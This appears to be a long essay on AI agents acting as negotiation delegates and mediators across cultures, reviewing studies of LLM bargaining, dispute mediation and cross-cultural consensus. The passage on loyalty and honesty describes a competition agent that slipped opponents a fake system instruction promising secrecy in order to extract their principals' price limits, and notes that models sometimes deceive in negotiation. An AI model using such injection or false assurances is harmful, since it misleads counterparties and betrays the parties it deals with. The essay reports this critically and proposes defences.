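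The reply is strong against many company gift policies but weaker against bribery law. Nearly every country forbids its own officials to take bribes, so a delegate that pays one "because everybody does" usually breaks local law as well as foreign law, and local people suffer most of the harm. For modest gifts, it is fairer to ask whether the recipient could tell her employer and the rival bidders about the gift without embarrassment than to judge by the type of object. The mooncakes would pass this test, but the watch or a weekend at a golf resort would not. A delegate shouldn't replace its principal's rules with this test on its own authority, but if it keeps having to return harmless presents, it should tell the principal, who can change the rule.

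## Negotiating for one party across cultures

Even if a delegate can tell a courtesy from a commitment, it still has to get its principal a good deal. Research on human negotiators suggests that getting a good deal is harder across cultures, partly because the two sides find out what the other wants in different ways.

### Asking questions and reading offers

In *Negotiating Globally*, Brett describes buying pumpkins for a children's party in a French village. A woman at a roadside stand had exactly the thirty Brett needed but wouldn't sell them all. When Brett asked why, the woman said she needed seeds to plant the next year. Brett bought all thirty and promised to return the seeds on 1 November.

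Researchers call the total value that both sides get from a deal their joint gains. Suppose faster delivery is worth $6,000 to a buyer and costs the supplier $2,000, while a longer warranty is worth $1,000 to the buyer and costs the supplier $5,000. If they meet halfway on both, the buyer gains $3,500 and the supplier loses $3,500, so the joint gain is zero. If the supplier speeds up delivery and the buyer gives up the longer warranty, the joint gain is $4,000, which they can share by adjusting the price. But they will find this trade only if they learn what matters most to each other.

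An American buyer would probably just ask which terms matter most to the supplier. Negotiators in high-context cultures such as Japan more often infer the other side's priorities from the pattern of offers. For example, a buyer might first ask for earlier delivery and a longer warranty, then for a smaller warranty extension, and then for no extension, keeping the same delivery date each time. An attentive supplier can then see that the date matters more to the buyer. *Culture and Negotiation*, a review by Brett and Crotty (2007), reports that negotiators who used their own culture's method well achieved equally high joint gains.

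The timing of offers matters too. Brett and Crotty describe a comparison of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs in which early offers were associated with higher joint gains for the Japanese and lower ones for the Americans. Exchanging information before the first offer showed the opposite pattern. The explanation they report is that Japanese negotiators use early offers to gather information, whereas for Americans an early offer acts as an anchor, a number that the rest of the talks stay close to.

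### When American and Japanese negotiators met

*Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation* (Brett and Okumura, 1998) compared 30 simulated negotiations between an American and a Japanese negotiator with 47 between Americans and 18 between Japanese. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either other group. They understood less about each other's priorities and were less able to use the information they had.

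*Negotiation behavior when cultures collide* (Adair, Okumura and Brett, 2001) found that Japanese managers tended to adopt the American style of direct questions and answers when they negotiated with Americans. Despite this adaptation, joint gains were lower than in negotiations within either culture, and the Americans still didn't understand the Japanese managers' priorities.

A later study that Brett and Crotty describe covered 191 pairs, from eight countries or territories, in which both members shared a high- or low-context style, and 45 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs exchanged information directly but seemed unable to turn it into good offers. In a much smaller study, Norwegian pairs achieved higher joint gains than Mexican pairs, and six mixed pairs did only as well as the Mexican pairs. The review reports the direction of these differences but not their monetary value.

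A delegate could combine the two methods by asking about the other side's priorities and also proposing two packages that its principal values equally, such as faster delivery at a higher price or slower delivery at a lower one. The other side's choice would reveal its priority even if it didn't state it. The delegate would still have to use that information in its next offer, which the mixed pairs failed to do.

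The evidence on Japanese negotiators is old. Baber notes in *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* that the study of early offers reused data collected in the late 1990s for the 2001 study, so the two are not independent. Gelfand, Brett and colleagues (2013) warn that a fixed picture of national styles can spread stereotypes and leave managers unprepared for a particular situation.

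Two other studies in Brett and Crotty's review show how much the situation can affect how a delegate negotiates. In one, having to answer to others made individualistic negotiators more competitive and collectivist ones more cooperative. In the other, American and Hong Kong negotiators received the same instruction to cooperate. The Americans took it to mean increasing joint gains, while the Hong Kong negotiators took it to mean aiming for an equal result. A principal who tells a delegate to "be cooperative" should therefore say which of these they want.

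### One model bargaining in English and Korean

Instructions can also have different effects when an AI delegate switches language. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain with each other over 12 items from American classified ads, such as cars, phones and furniture. The buyer and seller each had a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two took turns until one accepted or walked away, or until they reached 16 turns.

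Some buyers had instructions to be cooperative and concede readily, some to be headstrong and concede slowly, and the rest had no such instructions. Half of the sellers were told that they needed cash quickly. The two languages, three kinds of buyer and two kinds of seller made 12 combinations. Each ran three times per item, for 432 negotiations. Two English runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 430.

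The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of English runs and 77.3% of Korean runs. The rate was higher in Korean for 11 of the 12 items, and for the twelfth, every run in both languages ended in a deal. Cooperative buyers reached a deal in 98.6% of runs in both languages. The difference came from buyers with no special instructions, who reached a deal in 25.0% of English runs and 73.6% of Korean runs, and from headstrong buyers, who did so in 34.0% and 59.7%.

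To compare prices across items as different as phones and apartments, Eom and Khandwekar put them on a common scale:

z(p) = (p − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

A price at the buyer's target scores 0, and one at the seller's target scores 1. If those targets are $100 and $200, the English average of 0.513 is about $151 and the Korean average of 0.263 is about $126. The table uses the same targets to show prices in dollars.

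| Buyer | Seller needs cash | Deals in English | Deals in Korean | Average price in English | Average price in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No | 100% | 97% | $194 | $170 |
| No special instructions | No | 11% | 50% | $127 | $125 |
| Headstrong | No | 14% | 28% | $171 | $112 |
| Cooperative | Yes | 97% | 100% | $175 | $143 |
| No special instructions | Yes | 39% | 97% | $109 | $104 |
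| Headstrong | Yes | 54% | 92% | $132 | $103 |

Only negotiations that end in a deal produce a price, so the averages come from different sets of negotiations. The English averages of $127 and $171 come from four and five deals. Eom and Khandwekar use prices only to describe the deals, and do not conclude that bargaining in Korean is better for buyers in general. But almost all the cooperative buyers reached a deal in both languages, so their prices are easier to compare. They paid $24 less in Korean when the seller was in no hurry and $32 less when the seller needed cash, so the lower Korean prices are probably not just a result of which negotiations succeeded.

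Buyers' first offers were nearly the same in both languages. After that, sellers conceded the equivalent of $35 more in Korean, on the scale above, and buyers conceded about $9 less.

Sellers and buyers also softened more of their face-threatening acts in Korean than in English, according to labels from another model, Qwen3.7 Flash. The share was 11.7% in Korean and 3.6% in English for sellers, and 51.6% and 44.9% for buyers. The researchers only spot-checked these labels, and the figures don't show that politeness caused the concessions.

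When Qwen3.7 Flash played both roles, the agreement rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, though the confidence interval for the difference reached zero. Sellers again conceded about $12 more in Korean on the same scale.

Both agents always used the same language, so the experiment can't show whether the Korean-speaking seller, the Korean-speaking buyer or both caused the change. The persona instructions were in that language too, and the Korean text for "headstrong" may be a weaker instruction. The Korean-speaking agents bargained in dollars over translated American advertisements, so the results don't show how Koreans bargain.

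Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding that a principal could prevent. In English, negotiations between buyers with no special instructions and sellers who were in no hurry often broke down. In 28 of the 32 runs that did, the buyer left, typically within eight turns, after treating its target price as the most it could pay. A principal should therefore give its delegate both a target and a separate limit as numbers, which also translate more reliably than a word like "headstrong".

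### Three games in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between four models, all released by 2024, in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati for *The Language of Bargaining*. Their results don't show that AI agents are more agreeable in every language except English.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, but 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The drop to 88.3% in Hindi was not statistically significant. The first offer averaged 43.3 out of 100 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. Talks took longer in all three Indian languages than in English.

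In a buyer-seller game, at least 97% of negotiations in every language ended in a deal, and the languages did not differ significantly in which side gained more. In the third game, where players swapped two kinds of resources, they exchanged more in each Indian language than in English (about 19 units compared with 16) but ended with similar totals.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than the language. In the buyer-seller game, the most the buyer would pay was 20 units above the least the seller would take. In English, GPT-4o captured between 19.1 and 20.0 of those units as the seller, while GPT-3.5 captured less than one. Sellers' average share varied only from 7.1 units in English to 8.2 in Hindi. A company worried about unequal results should compare models before it compares languages.

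Sinha and colleagues also replaced their English instructions to bargain in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati with instructions written in the target language, which made little difference in the ultimatum game. That suggests the effect came from the conversation rather than the instructions. But these instructions only named a language, and an instruction to be headstrong may be harder to translate.

### Warm and dominant agents

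In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), friendly AI agents did better than hostile ones, mostly because the other side was less likely to walk away. For the study, 278 people from over 40 countries competed by writing instructions for AI negotiators. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the price of household goods and over rental and employment contracts. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

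GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. An agent could be high or low on both. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but in the contract negotiations they earned slightly less per deal. Dominant agents got better terms but were more likely to end up without a deal.

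An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. A cold agent that gains $40 per deal but reaches a deal in only 60% of its talks averages $24 per talk, while a warm agent that gains $30 per deal and reaches one in 90% of its talks averages $27. But Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly.

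Warm agents asked more questions, gave thanks more often and used more positive language. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't compare cultures, so it is unclear whether the same behavior would work on someone who finds direct questions pushy. The competition also consisted of one-off negotiations between AI systems. Agents rated their own satisfaction with each negotiation, and when such ratings were checked against people's, the two correlated only moderately (0.58, where 1 is perfect).

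MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well for itself, and the other agents were satisfied too. A counterpart's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a delegate has treated it fairly.

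### Rewriting offensive remarks

In *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024) tried adding a third agent to improve the tone of negotiations, at a time when models were weaker. Two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated in Chinese over a product, a house or a salary. The researchers made the seller or job seeker say something offensive in about 44% of turns, and the third agent rewrote those remarks before the other side received them. They chose Chinese because GPT-3.5 would probably have refused to produce such remarks in English.

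| Share of talks that ended in a deal | No offensive remarks | Offensive remarks | Offensive remarks, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| House | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| Salary | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The last column shows the best of several rewriting methods. Each figure comes from 100 simulated conversations, with no real negotiators taking part. The researchers told the rewriting agent where the offensive remarks were, so it didn't have to detect them.

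Rewriting also raised the product's average price from $38.14 to $42.20, so an agent that made only the seller more polite earned the seller about 11% more at the buyer's expense. A seller's delegate may word the seller's offers as politely as it likes, but a service that claims to help both sides would be favouring one of them if it made only that side more polite.

### Loyalty and honesty

A delegate's first duty is to its principal. It has to stay within the principal's limits, keep them secret, and pursue what the principal wants, which may include more than money. Brett could have haggled over the pumpkins, but that wasn't the custom at local markets, and the school might have wanted to buy from the same woman again. A delegate that knows only the price limit can't judge whether to haggle, so it needs to ask its principal how much the relationship matters.

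Keeping secrets is harder for an AI than for a person. One of the most successful agents in the competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". The agents that complied gave away their principals' limits. One precaution is to keep the limit in a separate program that tells the delegate only whether it may accept a given offer. This prevents the delegate from revealing the limit directly, though an opponent might still work it out by making many offers.

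Inject+Voss also broke the duty of honesty, because its assurance was false. Models may also deceive without such elaborate instructions. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four models with human negotiators, reports that the models occasionally used deceptive tactics. A delegate should have explicit instructions not to invent a rival bid, a deadline or a cost.

The delegate can be honest without revealing everything it knows. It can refuse to discuss its principal's limit, but lying about the limit is more controversial. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers recognise that, by convention, negotiators don't usually take statements about an acceptable price as statements of fact. But someone from another culture may not know this convention. The delegate can instead say "I can't discuss our limit", which is true and does little harm to the principal's position.

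A rule against false statements gives more protection to negotiators who ask about the other side's priorities than to those who infer them from offers. Suppose a buyer has no use for a longer warranty, but its delegate makes three offers in a row that require one, so that it can later drop the demand in exchange for a discount. The delegate hasn't stated anything false, but a supplier who infers priorities from offers has been misled each time.

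Many negotiators would call this normal padding, and a delegate that never padded its offers might get worse terms for its principal. A reasonable compromise is to let the delegate ask for more than it expects to get of something its principal wants, but not pretend that the principal wants something else. A buyer's delegate could ask for delivery in three weeks when five would do, but it shouldn't demand a warranty the buyer doesn't need.

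### Using the other side's courtesy

Suppose a delegate asks a supplier in Osaka for a 5% discount, and the supplier replies that this "would be a little difficult". The delegate correctly takes this as a refusal but asks again the next day and the day after, as if it hadn't understood, until the supplier must either refuse openly or give in. The delegate hasn't lied, and the discount would benefit its principal.

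Defenders of this tactic can call it ordinary bargaining. The supplier runs a business and is free to say no. People make concessions because they are tired, in a hurry or eager to be liked, and nobody expects the other side to give those concessions back. A special rule to protect polite suppliers might also treat them as unable to look after themselves, though the shopkeeper in Koutlaki's recording refused payment eight times and still got his money.

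Much of this is right. A delegate doesn't have to return a discount the supplier meant to give, and it may hold firm on price in any language. But the shopkeeper was safe because everyone present followed the same custom. Schoppa (1999), writing about international bargaining, cites laboratory experiments in which norms about legitimate tactics affected the outcome. Even hard bargainers rely on a shared idea of what is allowed. The delegate in Osaka relies on a custom that discourages the supplier from refusing openly, but ignores the part of that custom under which it should stop asking.

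One way to judge a concession is to ask whether the other side would still make it if it knew how the delegate had understood its words. A supplier that cuts its price to beat a competitor's real offer would still do so. A supplier that says "we will do our best" would object to learning that the delegate had recorded a promise, which is one reason to confirm commitments before they become binding. The supplier in Osaka probably would not give the discount if it knew that the delegate had understood its refusal from the start.

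After a soft refusal, the delegate can make it a rule to repeat the request only if it has something new to offer, such as a larger order or a later delivery date in return for the 5%. This leaves plenty of room for hard bargaining. The delegate should explain this limit to the principal before the talks begin, and refuse if the principal still wants it to keep pressing.

The rule matters more for AI than for people. A human buyer would probably be embarrassed to ask a third time and would have other work to do, but software can easily repeat a request a hundred times. It may also negotiate better than a person. *PieArena* (2026) describes AI agents that outperformed Yale MBAs trained in negotiation. Self-interest won't always restrain a delegate either, because people with poor alternatives may stay even when the other side treats them badly, as Curhan points out.

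If a company discovers that sellers' AI agents concede more in Korean than in English, it might tell its own delegate to bargain in Korean whenever it can. It could argue that each company is responsible for the negotiator it uses, just as it is for the lawyer it hires. That argument is fair between two large companies that can both test their software in different languages. But someone selling a used bicycle through an app has probably never heard of the problem and hasn't agreed to risk a lower price because of the language. The company's delegate should let such a seller choose the language and then keep to it.

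## Mediating a dispute between two parties

Unlike the parties to a deal, the people a mediator works with can't simply look for someone else, and they often arrive angry.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and colleagues designed the KODIS disputes to make people angry. Between November 2023 and June 2024, 4,061 people from over 75 countries each played a buyer or a seller in a text chat. The buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the listing named no player and that all sales were final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two sides read different versions of events, so each has good reason to think the other is lying.

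The parties can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Before the chat, each person divides 100 points among these issues, then earns a cash bonus of up to $3 based on the points they win. After eight messages, either side can make a final offer or walk away. About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deal-making talks.

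GPT-4o rated the anger in each message. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the talks that failed, sellers responded angrily and the buyers then grew angrier, whereas sellers in successful talks mostly didn't return the anger, and it faded. A mediator should therefore watch the reply to the first angry message at least as closely as the message itself. But this is only a correlation, and some sellers may have lost their tempers because they faced buyers who would never have settled.

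*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 of these disputes. Among the quarter of pairs who reported the most frustration, 33% failed to agree, compared with 6% among those who reported the least. Compassion mattered as well as anger, as when a seller wrote, "Oh, I'm sorry to hear that". An older emotion-recognition program had classed that message as sadness.

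The emotions in people's messages predicted their satisfaction less well outside the United States. Hale and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this relationship to American pairs. It explained about 24% of the variation in satisfaction among other American pairs, 21% among Canadians, 14% among Mexicans and 5% among South Africans. Hale and colleagues think that GPT-4o probably misreads South Africans' anger and that anger probably also has different effects there. None of the 13 countries they list separately is in East Asia, so the data provide little evidence about people from face cultures, who may go silent when they are offended.

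### Calming people down and finding a trade

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, added mediators to the same dispute. They recruited 164 Americans to play the seller against a GPT-4o buyer, with either no mediator, an AI mediator or one of 50 untrained people recruited online. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message, and GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above 7. Human and AI mediators had the same list of reasons to intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock and impossible demands.

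The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have been better at helping the two sides find a good trade where one existed, but that result was marginally significant.

The buyer valued a refund at 57 points, removal of the seller's review at 16, keeping the buyer's own review at 14 and an apology at 13. The average seller valued avoiding a refund at 39, removal of the buyer's review at 30, keeping the seller's own review at 16 and an apology at 15. A good trade would be a partial refund, which counts as half, with both reviews removed and apologies from both sides. The buyer would get about 58 points and the seller about 65, whereas both get nothing if either walks away.

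This calculation counts no loss for the party who apologizes, though apologizing can mean a great loss of face. In one of the conversations, a human mediator suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a refund, and both sides said they were willing, but the talks still collapsed over the reviews and an apology. An AI mediator should ask each party what an apology would mean to them before proposing one, because an apology meant as a courtesy can be taken as an admission of fault.

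The AI's advantage was over beginners, not professional mediators. Both the AI and the beginners could also see how each side had divided its points, which the parties in a real dispute would first have to confide. Less anger is not always better, because a seller who feels silenced may sign an agreement and then not keep it. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their emotions freely.

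### Bennett's six stages

People can settle the jersey dispute by dividing money and trading reviews, but they can't divide or trade beliefs about religion or what children owe their parents. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for mediators in disputes over such beliefs, based on Milton Bennett's six-stage Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (1986).

| Number | Stage | How a person treats cultural difference |
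|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Doesn't notice it or thinks it irrelevant ("live and let live") |
| 1 | Defense | Sees it as a threat and divides people into "us" and "them" |
| 2 | Minimization | Believes that everyone is the same underneath and shares the speaker's own values |
| 3 | Acceptance | Regards the other culture's way as real and equally valid |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can explain an issue from inside the other culture |
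| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between several cultures |

Bennett calls the first three stages ethnocentric, because people in them judge others by their own culture, and the last three ethnorelative. The model originally described a person's lasting outlook, but Lee and colleagues apply it to single messages.

The mediator receives different advice for each ethnocentric stage. With Denial, it should gently raise the cultural difference that the speakers have overlooked. With Defense, it should avoid comparing the cultures and stress shared concerns. With Minimization, it should ask people about their own customs, so they notice that what they call common sense is specific to their group. The advice has to match the stage because a question about shared concerns can calm someone in Defense but would confirm, for someone in Minimization, the belief that everybody is alike.

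### How the 1,661 dialogues were made

All the conversations are synthetic. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini each received a nationality, a belief and some goals, based on scenarios drawn from the World Values Survey. They began by discussing a harmless topic, such as choosing a gift. At a randomly chosen turn, one copy received a hidden instruction to voice the disagreement in the style of Denial, Defense or Minimization. A mediator model then spoke, the conversation resumed, and another model labelled the stage of each later message.

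In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore are choosing a housewarming present when they start discussing their friend's hard-drinking neighbours. Ryan thinks the neighbours will liven the place up. Mia answers, "No, that's not how it works", and calls heavy drinking immature. Without a mediator, she ends the conversation with "GOOD BYE!" When a mediator asks them what makes a good neighbour, they keep talking politely.

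For each of the 1,503 training dialogues, Lee and colleagues also generated a version in which the mediator had no advice about stages. They kept a dialogue only if the advised mediator did better on both measures. They did not filter the 158 test dialogues, and only 41 of those would have passed, so the training set overstates how often the advice helps.

### When to step in

In the first task, a model had to name the turn at which a mediator should speak. The right answer was always one of turns 3 to 8, so a random guess among them would be right about 17% of the time. The table shows how often six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, named the right turn. The second column shows their accuracy when they saw the whole dialogue, and the third when they reasoned step by step after each message and decided whether to speak.

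| Model | Whole dialogue | Message by message | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 18.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 17.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 30.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 6.3% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% | – |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 11.3% | 18.2% | 91.8% |

In most of the wrong answers, the model chose a turn that was too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose turn 3 in 82% of dialogues. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models tended to pick early turns, largely regardless of what the speakers said.

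That may be true, but the "right" turn is the one at which the hidden instruction arrived. By the dataset's labels, about 84% of the messages before that turn already touched on the contested subject. In one dialogue, an American and a Mongolian student start to disagree at turns 3 and 4 about whether it matters to make one's parents proud, but the dataset's correct answer is turn 8. Stepping in at turn 5 might have been hasty or sensible. The researchers ran several checks with human judges but never asked them when a mediator should step in.

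The scores after training need similar caution. For Denial and Minimization, the hidden instruction required set phrases, so a small model could do well by learning to spot "live and let live" or "deep down, we are all the same". Lee and colleagues tested for memorisation by retraining the models without certain topics, scenario texts or countries. The two larger models still found the right turn in 95% to 98% of dialogues on new topics or with new texts, and in 79% to 84% of those involving new countries. But the set phrases appeared in all of these dialogues too. People in a real dispute aren't instructed to use set phrases, and the test can't show how well the trained models would interpret what they say.

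The low scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable than the six in the table. The training result also suggests that language models can learn the task. If 1,503 examples were enough for three small models, the larger ones may mainly have lacked examples of what the test counts as the right moment. It would still be unsafe to assume, without testing on human disputes, that a newer model gets the timing right.

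### What to say, and how to score it

In the second task, the models wrote the mediator's message at the correct turn. GPT-4o-mini then simulated the rest of the conversation, and a labelling model estimated the speaker's stage after each message. The first measure, trajectory AUC, is roughly the number of stages the speaker has risen, averaged over the remaining conversation, so a speaker who rises and stays there scores higher than one who soon falls back.

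The six models scored between 0.68 and 1.44 without advice about stages, and between 0.74 and 1.54 with it. The dataset's own mediator messages averaged 1.64. In the three smaller models, Lee and colleagues could identify the speaker's stage almost perfectly from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. They conclude that the models had the relevant information but failed to use it in their messages.

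The second measure takes account of the labelling model's uncertainty. Instead of one stage, it uses a probability for each:

W = sign × Σ |F_before(i) − F_after(i)|, for i = 0 to 4

F(i) is the probability that the speaker is at stage i or lower. The sign is positive if the average stage rises and negative if it falls. In one example, the speaker is certainly in Defense (stage 1) before the mediator speaks and equally likely to be in Minimization (stage 2) or Acceptance (stage 3) afterwards.

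| Stage i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F after | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.5, and the average stage rises from 1 to 2.5, so the score is +1.5. Half of the probability has moved up one stage and half has moved up two.

Both measures treat every step up as progress, including the step from Denial to Defense. In the unmediated version of the gift dialogue, the Mongolian student goes from "live and let live" to "I'm not going to change my mind about this". Lee and colleagues say the conversation gets worse, but their scale counts the change as a gain of one stage. A mediator that made an indifferent person hostile would therefore score higher.

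Human judges accepted about 73% of the stage labels. When shown two mediated conversations, they preferred the higher-scoring one 72% of the time. Their ratings correlated fairly closely with the first measure (0.64) when the question quoted the definition of Acceptance, but less closely (0.37) when they were asked whether the mediator had helped the two speakers understand each other. The measure is better at detecting talk that sounds like Acceptance than at detecting mutual understanding.

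### Is acceptance the right goal?

After the mediator speaks, all of Mia's messages count as Acceptance, but in the last one she still says that heavy drinking disrupts the peace. Her opinion couldn't have changed, because the instructions to the speakers ruled out any change of belief and banned phrases such as "You've convinced me". Lee and colleagues think the method worked as intended, since people can keep their views and still treat the other side's as legitimate. That is a good result for a disagreement about neighbours or presents.

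However, people may speak politely while still holding the same grievance. The researchers acknowledge that they measure only what people express, and that apparent acceptance may be a way to save face or avoid conflict. Someone who thinks it rude to argue in front of a third person would score well almost at once. A mediator trained on these scores could learn to elicit polite words without resolving the dispute.

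A harder problem is that a party may be right to object. Suppose a domestic worker tells her employer abroad that he has no right to keep her passport, and he replies that every employer in his country does it. If she answers, "That's just wrong, we would never do that", her message fits Defense. The mediator's advice is then to avoid the contrast and look for shared concerns, perhaps a well-run household. If she says instead that everyone has a right to their own passport, her appeal to a universal value is a sign of Minimization. Because the scale doesn't account for whether an objection is justified, the mediator scores best in both cases if the worker comes to call the practice equally valid.

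Lee and colleagues foresee some of this and warn against using the model to "engineer compliance" or to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. They ask for disclosure when someone deploys a system to change people's views without their knowledge. They point out that the stages describe messages, so one Defense message doesn't make its speaker a bigot. These are reasonable replies to the risks of misuse and stereotyping, but they don't change the score, so the mediator in the passport case would still score highly for persuading the worker.

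A mediator that moves people along this scale isn't neutral between the parties, because its task is defined as shifting only one speaker's stance. It isn't neutral about values either, because a believer who holds that only one religion is true can't call another equally valid without giving up part of that belief.

No mediator is free of values. Calm discussion, equal turns and voluntary agreement are values too, and some cultures would rather have a respected elder decide. But people can accept a procedure without changing their beliefs, and they can refuse it before it starts. In the common view of mediation that Hale and Gratch describe, the parties have to accept only a procedure, in which the mediator stays neutral, imposes no solution and lets them decide.

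A more modest goal would fit that view better. Each party should be able to state the other's position in words the other accepts, and both should freely agree on what to do next. Ryan and Mia can do this without agreeing about drink. The domestic worker can fully understand why her employer keeps her passport and still demand it back, and the mediator shouldn't treat its return as negotiable. A company that wants its staff to reach Acceptance can run a course with that aim stated in the title.

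### Agreement between simulated cultures

Some researchers have tried to calculate a compromise between cultures without asking the people concerned. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats negotiation as a game between two language models, each trained on one country's answers to the World Values Survey. It uses eight such models, one each for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand.

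Each player starts with a few guidelines, which are statements of principle with reasons, and divides its emphasis among them. A guideline's value to a player, its utility, has three parts:

U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how closely the guideline resembles the player's original position. Acceptance is how closely it resembles the other player's current guidelines, and novelty is how much it differs from the player's earlier proposals. A program measures the resemblance by turning sentences into lists of numbers.

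In each round, the method finds a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only how it divides emphasis among its guidelines. Each player then looks for a new guideline that would do better against the other's current mix. The game ends when neither can find one.

Zhang and colleagues tested their game on seven pairs of countries, using questions from a set of 457 contested topics, and compared it with two simpler methods. In the first, each model revised its answer once with the other culture in mind. In the second, the models debated, and their answers drifted towards the American position. The game produced answers nearer the middle, and the models kept 56% of their original value orientations, compared with 50% under the other methods.

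The game scored 84% and the others about 40% on a measure of how acceptable each side's text was to the other model. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper treats higher as better, but its printed formula divides the final gap between the models by the initial gap, so a higher score should mean that less of the gap had closed.

The utility formula can also favour vagueness. In an invented example, a player begins with "Girls and boys should attend the same schools", which has a consistency of 0.9 but an acceptance of only 0.3. "Every child deserves a good education" scores 0.7 on both. If each has a novelty of 0.4, the first statement has a utility of 6.8 and the second 7.8. The second scores higher although it doesn't settle whether the schools should be mixed.

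In one case study, models of an English-speaking culture and an African-Islamic one converged on "Respect Sovereignty", with human rights as a secondary concern, but nobody whose rights were at stake had any say. The equilibrium means only that neither model could score higher under a formula that the researchers chose. People can consent only if they know what they are giving up and can refuse, and a model trained on survey averages can't refuse on their behalf. Zhang and colleagues warn that without oversight, automated negotiation of this kind could entrench dominant views and silence minorities. A mediator could still use the method to list possible compromises, as long as the actual parties are free to reject them all.

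### Cooperation without a change of mind

Experiments with people suggest that AI can help opponents work together while each keeps their own opinion. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) paired 482 people with a partner who either shared their views or didn't. Some received AI message suggestions that matched their own views and style, while others received "relational" suggestions, which also considered whether their partner agreed with them. Shirado's slides, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025), describe a third group that had no AI.

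After the chat, each pair played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suggestions based only on the user's own views widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded and opposed pairs. Relational suggestions raised cooperation between opposed pairs to the level of like-minded ones. Shirado describes the effect as a change in how people say things rather than in what they say.

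*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) extended the idea to groups. In 80 sessions, 711 Americans discussed topics such as immigration and could change groups after each three-minute round. With relational suggestions, the tendency to group with like-minded people fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suggestions that reinforced the user's own stance did not reduce it significantly, and showing people a written instruction to acknowledge others' points had no detectable effect on it.

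Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the mixing came from people staying with those they disagreed with. That is a much fairer goal for a mediator than a rise on Bennett's scale. But users left 96% of the suggestions they adopted unedited, so some of the apparent goodwill may have come from the model. The groups differed in political opinion within one country, so whether the same suggestions would seem friendly to someone from a different culture is still an open question.

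An AI can also speak for people who are absent. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, 2026) had students work on a task while a chatbot presented another group's views, and compared this with reading a document. Students who used the chatbot became less anxious about the other group, though Hata calls the drop only "directional". The document did more to make students want future contact. In a mediation, such a chatbot would raise the same problem as the simulated cultures, because the other party hasn't approved what it says.

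Better wording can even backfire. In a thesis by Dempsey (2026), people wrote to each other before playing economic games. In trust games, they earned less when an AI edited the messages for tone and clarity. The harm was greatest in prisoner's dilemmas where betrayal was most tempting. Perhaps editing made empty promises sound as sincere as real ones. A mediator in the jersey dispute can reduce that risk by proposing that the sales platform hold the refund until the seller has the jersey back, so neither side has to judge the other by tone.

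## Testing an intermediary and deciding when a person must take over

After a designer sets an intermediary's role and its rules on politeness, disclosure and commitments, someone has to check that it follows them. The usual scores for translation software don't help much, because they measure how closely a translation matches the original text or a reference translation.

### Why accuracy scores miss failures of norms

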